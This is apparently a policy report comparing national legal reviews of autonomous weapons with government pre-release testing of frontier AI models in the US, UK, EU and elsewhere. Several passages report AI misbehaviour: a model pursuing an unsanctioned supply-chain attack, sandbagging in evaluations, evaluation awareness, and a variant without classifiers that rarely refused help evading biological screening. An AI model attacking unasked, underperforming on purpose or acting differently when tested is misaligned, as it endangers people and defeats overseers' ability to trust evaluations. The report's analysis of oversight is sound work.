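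The meetings produced public summaries and a group of officials, academics and industry specialists who know each other's methods. A ministry that wants to set up a review can ask these people for advice. But attendance was voluntary and most of the states involved were like-minded, so the meetings did little to reach governments that see no need for reviews.

By the second meeting, participants were also discussing elements of good practice for reviewing autonomous weapons. Goussac, Liivoja and four other specialists, including Jevglevskaja, have since worked on a fuller text, *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*. In 2025, Goussac and Liivoja described it as forthcoming and previewed some of the thinking behind it.

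One of their points is that if a review concludes that the normal or expected use of a system would be unlawful, that advice should override any advice in favor of using it. If the review concludes that the use would be lawful, the decision-maker can still weigh technical, military, ethical and political advice before deciding whether to go ahead. Belgium and Norway, where the finding is formally only advice, would have to change their rules to make a finding of unlawfulness binding.

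They also want reviewers to spend less time on whether a system counts as a "weapon" or as "new". They recommend a functional approach, in which the reviewer asks whether international law regulates anything the system does and, if so, checks whether the system can comply. Commercial software that suggests targets in drone images would get a review whether or not it counts as a weapon, because law regulates the choice of targets.

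Their third concern is speed. Armies increasingly buy AI systems the way they buy services, with frequent updates, so a single review before purchase can quickly go out of date. Goussac and Liivoja want states to schedule legal reviews at set points in these faster purchasing procedures.

These are sensible recommendations, but secrecy limits the evidence behind them. Goussac and Liivoja acknowledge that states have made relatively little of their practice public. They relied on government submissions to international talks and on consultations with experts. They could therefore learn what reviewers consider good practice, but would have had more trouble showing that a particular practice leads to better decisions.

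### What the talks on autonomous weapons decided

The governments sent their submissions to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) tried to agree on elements of a possible new instrument, including legal reviews.

Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, states "should" review autonomous weapons, in addition to meeting their existing legal obligations. They should also review any later change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. The draft encourages states to exchange relevant practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information", which are two of the main reasons for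 secrecy.

The campaign Stop Killer Robots found this too weak. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, it pointed out that Article 36 already legally requires the states it binds to review weapons. The campaign wanted the whole text to become binding law.

The UK took a different view when the group met again from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate particularly valued the passage on legal reviews for the voluntary exchange of practice, which could build international confidence in the standards reviewers apply. She also suggested that a modification should need a new review if its impact was "material", a term legal reviewers already know. The chair considered "substantially" too ambiguous and then used "material" throughout the revised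 draft.

The delegates also disagreed about testing. Ukraine wanted simulations that realistically reproduce the circumstances of use, while the UK wanted to require simulations only when necessary. Stop Killer Robots had warned in March that simulations could give only an indication of how simpler, deterministic systems would behave, and could not reliably test more complex ones. The disagreement about testing mattered more in practice than the choice between "material" and "substantial", because none of the nine procedures in SIPRI's compendium required reviewers to run their own tests. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC described the draft's requirements on testing in realistic and variable environments as essential.

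By the last day, the paragraph on legal reviews used "must", which looks considerably stronger than "should". Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, put a narrower reading on the record. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate accepted "must" only as a reference to obligations that each state already had, and said that each state would conduct the reviews in accordance with them. She added that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. On this reading, the paragraph gave no state a new duty to review weapons.

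The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report's description of an autonomous weapon could still affect national reviews. Earlier drafts covered weapons and "functionally integrated" technological components, but the final wording covers a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

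Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), thinks this change may widen the range of equipment that states must review. His example is a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as functionally integrated. In a modern network, however, many sensors and programs can contribute to an attack, and their roles can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording could cover every sensor or program capable of contributing, and Article 36 might then require states to review each one. The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

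The chair also recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. Several national definitions of a weapon depend on purpose. The Dutch one, for example, covers instruments intended to cause harm. If states adopt the group's approach in their own reviews, their definitions will move closer together. Otherwise, a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon under the group's description but be exempt from review under a state's own definition.

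The group asked the Convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026, to endorse the elements and decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Decisions under the Convention need consensus among its 128 parties, and the proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed on 21 November to spend up to two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The conference created no new legal duty for states to review autonomous weapons or to show their reviews to others.

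### Whether a customary duty exists

If customary law already required weapons reviews, the failure to agree on a new treaty would matter less. A customary rule requires both a general practice among states and their belief that the law requires it. Jevglevskaja concludes that state practice in reviewing weapons is too limited and uneven to show such a duty. Scholars disagree about whether the duty exists, according to *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, which also finds some evidence that any customary duty would be narrower than the one in Article 36.

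At the September talks, Ukraine called weapons reviews an "emerging standard of international law" and argued that the group's text could help the standard develop. It also observed that some states outside the Protocol review weapons effectively, while some parties have no procedure. This is accurate, but it does little to show that customary law requires reviews. The US government regards its reviews as a matter of policy, and the parties without procedures are failing to do what they expressly promised. Türkiye stated that its acceptance of the text was not an admission that the text reflected settled customary law.

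Jevglevskaja's conclusion seems the safer one for now. Anyone who calls the rule "emerging" concedes that it is not yet fully established. Secrecy also makes it harder to show that the rule is customary law. Even if a state reviews every weapon it buys, lawyers can't count those reviews as evidence of general practice unless they know about them.

### Can openness reinforce itself?

SIPRI has been more hopeful. In its announcement of the 2015 paper, Boulanin suggested that more transparency about procedures could become "a virtuous circle". A state that describes its procedure can show that it takes the law seriously. Other states can copy the procedure or use it to improve their own. As more states do so, they can develop common guidance, which gives everyone more confidence in the reviews and so more reason to be open about them.

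States also have a financial reason to cooperate. Testing an autonomous weapon takes expertise and equipment that many states lack, and Boulanin expects cooperation to reduce the cost. States can freely describe their review committees to each other, but this doesn't reduce the testing each has to do. They would save the most by sharing test methods and results, but military secrecy and manufacturers' rights hinder this.

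Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the provision, objects that better national reviews cannot replace internationally agreed rules. A reviewer can only apply existing law, so even a more careful one cannot ban a weapon that the law permits.

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of violations, for instance against wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects may stop being military targets before the weapon strikes, as when a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning is carrying commuters again.

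Neither restriction appears in the group's September draft. A reviewer who shares the ICRC's doubts might therefore reject an autonomous weapon that targets soldiers, while an equally careful reviewer in another country approves it for use in places without civilians. Exchanging procedures may not resolve this, because they disagree about what the general rules of war imply for a new kind of weapon. A specific ban would settle the question for the states that accepted it.

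Openness can still be useful despite this objection, because any new ban would need someone in each country to check weapons against it. Goussac and Liivoja agree that national reviews do not have the same effect as international rules, but they expect the reviews to help states carry out such rules. National reviews and international rules conflict mainly when a government offers to improve its reviews as a reason for not negotiating a treaty.

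### What has converged since 2006

The number of states that review weapons, the most basic measure of progress, has grown slowly. SIPRI put the number of states known to have a formal procedure at fewer than 20 in 2015, close to Jevglevskaja's count six years later. Without the seven states that she lists based only on official statements, the number rose from nine in 2006 to thirteen in 2021. Some of the four additions may already have had procedures in 2006 that the ICRC had not heard about.

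The same states also keep appearing. Five of the six states at SIPRI's 2015 seminar were among the ICRC's original nine, as were seven of the nine in the 2017 compendium. If the virtuous circle exists, it has mostly involved governments that were already fairly open. Australia's meetings may have widened the group, but they are too recent to have shown up in any count of procedures.

States' stated positions have moved closer together. Recent international statements on military AI, including the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit, refer to legal reviews. In September 2026, the members of the expert group, including the UK and the US, accepted one working description of an autonomous weapon, whereas Boulanin had found their definitions very different eleven years earlier.

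The reviews themselves show much less sign of convergence. None of the later guidance obliges states to settle the differences that SIPRI recorded in 2017, and outsiders still cannot compare the findings. Two allies that plan to buy the same weapon could compare findings without publishing anything, if each finished its own review before reading the other's.

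## How national reviews of AI models differ

Each government that tests AI models has built its review on the powers and agencies it already had. These governments have no shared treaty article to start from, whereas weapons reviewers in different countries mostly do. The US runs two federal reviews, one through its standards agency and one through an intelligence agency. The UK depends on developers' cooperation. Since August 2026, the EU has had the power to order a company to open its model to inspection.

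The table compares these four reviews as they stood in December 2026.

| | US: Executive Order 14409 | US: CAISI | UK: AISI | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential order, voluntary for developers | Agreements with developers | Voluntary cooperation | Article 92 of the AI Act, compulsory |
| Risks tested | Offensive cyber ability | National security risks, mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Similar to CAISI's, plus safeguards and model behavior | Systemic risks and compliance with the Act |
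| Threshold | Classified | None that binds developers | None that binds developers | No test score; a suspected breach of the Act can justify action |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Varies by agreement | One to two weeks in the 2024 plan, more after a worrying result | No fixed length |
| Who decides | NSA director, on whether the order covers the model | Developer, on release | Developer, on release | European Commission |
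| After a bad result | Early access for government and trusted partners | Findings go to the developer and other agencies | Findings go to the developer and government | Urgent restrictions or fines, if the company broke the Act |

### The American order on frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities, and required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, but must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

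The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together.

The 30 days are counted back from the date a developer's partners get access to a model, not from its public release. A company that plans to give an electricity operator access on 31 March could give the government access from 1 March. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's. Testing must come first, since the NSA can hardly decide whether a model is covered without examining it, but the order sets no time limit for that testing. A developer cannot hold the government to the 30 days in court, because the order creates no rights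 enforceable against the United States.

A high score does not block a release under the order, which expressly bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The main effect of a high score is to give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same model. Elsewhere, the order asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

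According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a dangerous model could still escape proper review if a major developer declined to take part, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the problem. The order does not define which models are covered, and it relies on money Congress had already approved for other work.

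A White House official told Stanciuc that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The White House did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

### How voluntary the American review is

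The government had meanwhile shown that it could stop a release without the framework. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

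Adam Conner describes this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). He argues that a company that has watched the government pull a competitor's model will not feel free to refuse a request. The think tank opposes the administration on many issues, but the main events are not in doubt. OpenAI itself described the government's request, and the Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

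Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects mainly to the lack of published rules, court review and authority from Congress. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order invokes no statute that would allow compulsory licensing and predicts that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it.

All these events happened before the agencies had completed the framework, so they are weak evidence of how it works. They do show the limits of the order's bar on licensing. The bar applies only to one section of one order, and the Commerce Department used a different power. Conner calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order, which seems right as a matter of policy but overstates the conflict with the order's text.

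In the weapons cases, too, a review's formal status was a poor guide to its influence. Belgium's commission only gives advice, but that advice is usually followed. An American developer deciding whether to cooperate with a review described as "voluntary" also has to consider the export controls. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

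### The NSA as both standard-setter and judge

Under the order, the NSA helps design the cyber benchmark and set the threshold, and its director then makes the decision on each model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes. If the benchmark misses an important kind of attack, the agency best placed to notice helped design it. Liu also objects that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get commercially valuable access before everyone else.

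She proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff who know the subject, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners.

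The order partly addresses this criticism by requiring the NSA director to consult other officials. But those officials, CISA's director and the president's advisers, belong to the same administration, and the order does not require any of them to repeat the tests. The White House has kept the framework secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it adds the separation of roles that the order lacks.

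The government can reasonably keep the tests secret, because a published benchmark could show attackers which techniques it considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. Liu's proposal would preserve this secrecy, but the research centers she names work under contracts with the defense department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the companies, but much less independent of the agency whose work they were checking. Sweden's weapons delegation has a similar problem, because its technical experts come from agencies that submit projects to it.

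### CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force

CAISI's work is older and broader than the NSA's role under the order. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which joined earlier partners. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and the Commerce Secretary had made it the industry's main federal contact for testing.

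Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and staff from other agencies can take part in the tests. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI can therefore examine much the same cyber abilities as the NSA, as well as biological and chemical risks that the order's benchmark leaves out. Its findings can lead developers to improve their products voluntarily.

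The "SI" in the center's new abbreviation, CAISSI, stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Both abbreviations appear in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November request for comments on draft guidance.

Executive Order 14409 gives CAISI no formal role in deciding which models are covered. The agencies that designed the framework had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the order does not list the Secretary among the officials whom the NSA director consults about individual models. The same model may therefore go through two federal reviews with different criteria. Similarly, American armed services that buy the same weapon may each review it, although their lawyers often share reviews. The order's published terms do not specify how much the NSA and CAISI share their results.

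CAISI's position is insecure. Its role comes from the Commerce Secretary's directions rather than from a law of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to give it a basis in law. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has also lost two directors in 2026, one within days of his hiring, and that NIST's head is filling the post temporarily.

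The White House has meanwhile developed closer ties with the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. All of these accounts come from unnamed sources, none of whom described an altered finding.

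Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, in the autumn. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says its job is to carry out a White House accord with six frontier developers. Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. One of its leaders is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). These tasks could affect future tests but do not include testing models before release.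 The first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so the NSA and CAISI kept their existing roles.

### The UK's advisory testing

AISI can test only what companies agree to supply. The UK government says AISI's findings inform regular contact with AI companies, national security partners and other countries, and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions".

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has limited time and must choose which models to review. In its first year, it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. A model with ordinary general abilities but exceptional hacking skill could meet the NSA's threshold under the American order and still be a low priority by that standard. AISI has since studied specialized systems too. In October 2026, it published research on filtering the training data of open-weight protein models,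 whose parameters anyone can download. The filtering worked as a safeguard, but its effect did not necessarily last after further training.

The same month, AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software or services the target relies on. AISI was studying the model's behavior, while the American order requires tests of what a model is able to do in cyberspace. A model can score highly on such a test whether or not it would attack anyone unasked, so an institute that studies both ability and behavior can find a problem that the NSA's benchmark was not designed to measure.

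In its October post on technical best practice, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its view of the emerging challenges for frontier AI organizations. Companies are not legally required to follow the advice, but it may influence developers that want to keep a good relationship with the government. If they adopt it widely, it could give AISI the common standard it has lacked for judging how carefully companies prepare their models.

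### The EU's power to demand access

From 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the power to evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Neither AISI nor CAISI has this power. The AI Office may use it when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act. It may also investigate systemic risks, which are serious risks that the most capable models could spread widely across the EU. An alert from the EU's independent scientific panel is one likely reason to start such an investigation.

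The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue about the company's own tests and safeguards. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates the model. A request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines for refusing. The Commission can then test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's access can extend to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the computers that run it. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging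 of what the inspectors do, so that the company cannot watch the test and adjust the model to it.

These rules put the EU in a stronger legal position than the UK or CAISI, but they do not provide for a test before every release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. An unfinished model therefore probably falls outside Article 92, even if it has dangerous abilities. The American agreements, by contrast, expressly cover unreleased models.

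The regulation also doesn't specify how long an evaluation should last, although the Commission sets a deadline for the company to provide access. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for more certainty. He argued that evaluation periods should match a model's complexity and risk, with longer periods for models that pose systemic risks. The final rules on access contain no such requirement.

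Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions of a model without safety measures, as well as the version meant for the public. The regulation does not mention such versions, but its reference to employee-level access may include them, and inspectors who have a model's weights could often remove the safeguards themselves. American reviewers often receive these versions under the voluntary arrangement.

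### Proportionality and what follows a bad result

Under the general EU law principle of proportionality, a measure must suit its aim and go no further than that aim requires. The regulation applies this principle by requiring the Commission to specify the access it wants, which must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

Two European evaluations could follow the same rule and use very different levels of access. If the AI Office wants to know whether a chatbot tells ordinary users how to break into a company's network, it can probably find out by sending questions through the customer interface, and a demand for the weights would be hard to justify. The case for deeper access is much stronger if the office suspects that the model deliberately performs badly in tests, which is usually called sandbagging. Uuk cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an independent testing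 organization, which warned that its methods were "not robust to sandbagging".

The Commission needs more than a bad test result to keep a model off the market. It can issue an urgent order only if it makes an initial finding that the company has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must issue such an order before it opens formal proceedings. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The maximum fine is generally 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

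Verdicts under the European system depend on the company's conduct as well as the model's abilities, which makes them difficult to compare with a benchmark score. A company that discovers a dangerous ability, reports it properly and takes adequate precautions could face no penalty, while a company with a less capable model could be fined for refusing access.

### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

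Developers do most of the testing before a model is released in Europe. The AI Act requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is public and easy to apply, but it measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do, so it can exclude dangerous models and include fairly harmless ones.

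The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the requirements and show its compliance in some other way.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must use rigorous tests, make a serious effort to draw out what the model can do, and guard against the model deceiving its testers. They should also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. They report the results to the AI Office when they put the model on the market.

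The Code leaves signatories to define and justify the level of risk they consider acceptable. Two companies can therefore follow the same Code, obtain the same result and reach different decisions about release. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, but the Code does not set a single test score that decides release for every company. Europe has more law on AI evaluations than the UK, but it has no threshold for cyber or biological abilities that a British reviewer could copy.

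### Other national approaches

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France have mostly built institutes for research and technical advice. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside an existing information-technology agency. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on companies to cooperate and sets no penalties for those that don't. Singapore gave the role to a research center at Nanyang Technological University. Canada started its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

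South Korea also opened an institute at a public research organization in November 2024. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks. This is closer to the EU's approach than to Britain's, because the law makes the company responsible for the assessment.

France has a national institute and is also subject to the EU's rules. The government founded the institute in 2025 by connecting existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and a national testing laboratory, without creating a new legal authority. The institute can study a model, but the power to compel an evaluation under Article 92 belongs to the Commission. So France can improve its testing without changing who decides whether a company has broken European law.

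China regulates services that are built on AI models and offered to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. A technical document issued in 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee listed 31 risks, including discrimination, violations of privacy and content that threatens the socialist system. One of its tests required a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.

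China published a numerical threshold, while the American one remains secret. The two thresholds also concern different dangers. A chatbot that refuses every forbidden political question could still help an expert attack a computer network, and a model highly skilled at hacking could fail the Chinese test because it discusses politics too freely. Chinese institutes also research severe risks, but the compulsory review before a public launch has focused more on what the service tells its users.

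### One model under several reviews

A hypothetical model makes the differences easier to compare. It is mediocre at hacking but gives unusually good help with dangerous biological work. Its American developer has agreements with CAISI and AISI and plans to sell the model in Europe.

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA would probably find that the model falls below the cyber threshold. The model would then not count as a covered frontier model, so the government would have no reason under the order to ask for 30 days of access. CAISI could still find the biological risk under its own agreement and tell the developer. AISI might find the same risk and recommend stronger safeguards. Neither institute could order the developer to delay the launch, although another part of the American government might try to restrict the model under a different law.

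In Europe, the developer would have to assess the biological risk itself if the model fell into the systemic-risk category. A careful company would find the problem, add safeguards and report both to the AI Office. If the company missed it, the scientific panel might raise an alert after release, when people would already be using the model, and the AI Office could then demand access.

The NSA's finding would be correct within its scope, since the order covered only cyber abilities. A headline such as "US clears model, Britain raises alarm" would misdescribe both findings. CAISI and AISI might agree completely about the model's biological abilities, which the NSA would never have measured.

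### Law, resources and ideas of risk

The AI Office has the legal power to insist on access, which AISI lacks. European law also requires an official to identify a suspected breach before ordering a model off the market. More staff or better tests would not change either rule. The American case is less clear-cut, because export controls gave the government strong influence over a review that remained formally voluntary.

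Money and expertise explain other differences. CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's budget. Europe is short of qualified people with no recent ties to the industry. When the Commission appoints an outside evaluator, it must consider the evaluator's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The European Medicines Agency considers drug-industry jobs held in the previous three years. Uuk recommended that stricter rules eventually apply, but that people be allowed to come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few others could do the work. The final regulation requires evaluators to declare their interests, which the draft did not.

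National reviews cover different risks largely because governments have different ideas of what they should protect. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The American order concentrates on cyberattacks and infrastructure security, and Conner traces it to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift away from the concerns of President Biden's 2023 order, which put more emphasis on whether AI systems follow human values. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

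The American view of the risk can change quickly because a president can replace an order in a day, while the EU usually needs its Parliament and member governments to amend the AI Act. A report commissioned by the Super Intelligence Force will cover biosecurity and the control of models as well as cyberattacks, so the American view may broaden again. Until it does, a larger budget would let CAISI run more biological tests, but the order would still direct the NSA to judge models only on their cyber abilities.

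## Which governments see a model before release and what they disclose

Nobody can compare two national reviews unless both institutes had access to the same model and can say what they found. News broke in September 2026 that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from AISI, which ruled out some comparisons. Secrecy about findings is a smaller obstacle, because institutes can tell each other a lot without revealing their tests.

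### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests and add other safeguards around it, mainly classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Tests through the public interface, where all these safeguards are active, show what an ordinary user can get from the product. But if the product refuses to help with a dangerous pathogen, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is blocking the answer.

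Testers need a version of a model without its safeguards to measure what it can do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of such versions and warns that the results do not describe the models as released to the public.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from a private biosecurity organization, shows how much test results depend on which version of a model is tested. SecureBio tested several variants of one OpenAI model, including some with full production safeguards, one with the biological classifiers switched off, and one with no biological safeguards. When asked for help evading biological screening, the production variants refused every time. An early variant without the classifiers rarely refused, so the model's own training added very little protection. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that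 refused every request. A government institute with access to only the production version would have seen only refusals and missed the weakness.

A tester with access to the weights can study the model's internal computations and train it further to see whether a little training removes the safeguards or brings out a hidden ability. Running the model on the institute's own computers also keeps secret test questions away from the developer. Every government gets this access to open-weight models on the day they are released. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the planned American review covers only closed models, which their developers keep under tight control. Other governments depend on the developer's cooperation for access to the weights of these models.

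A developer's internal records can show how a model behaves outside tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the model's behavior during training and another that uses internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, to forecast misbehavior. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) A tester without such records can report only how the model behaved in tests, which is a growing limitation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness, or recognizing when it is being tested, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

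### The dispute over AISI's access

The American government has taken more control of early access to AI models since the summer. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and lifted them in July. In August, CNBC reported that organizations now needed government approval to join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programs. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

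On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, only to vetted users. The Financial Times reported the following week that the UK's AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organizations did. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a major model had been kept from AISI before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower and probably safer claim that AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

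AISI could still use Fable 5.1 like anyone else and check whether its safeguards held, but it could not properly measure the model's biology and cybersecurity capabilities without those safeguards.

The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release. The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

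The EU did not get Mythos 5.1 either. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that concern about the model's hacking abilities prompted the negotiations. If ENISA and an American body had compared their latest results that week, the results would have been for two different models.

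According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with three models the companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

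It is less clear whether the request also explains the case of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released that model more than three weeks before Politico's report, so either the request was already weeks old by then or Anthropic acted on its own reading of what the government wanted. The announcement fits both explanations. In it, Anthropic wrote that only a set of American organizations had access and that it was working with the government to extend access to others, including some abroad.

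The administration gave two reasons. The first was that it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is a sensible reason to give defenders a head start on a model that is good at hacking, but a weaker reason to exclude a few testers in an allied government, whose findings might help those defenders.

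A senior official also told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra seems to conflict with that statement, unless the Americans had already finished with the model, since the White House had asked only to go first.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

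The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Such a law would stop a company from refusing AISI access on its own initiative. But a British law could hardly stop the White House from asking an American company to wait, and the company could respond by launching later in Britain. The EU's compulsory powers, which probably don't cover unreleased models, would not have helped either.

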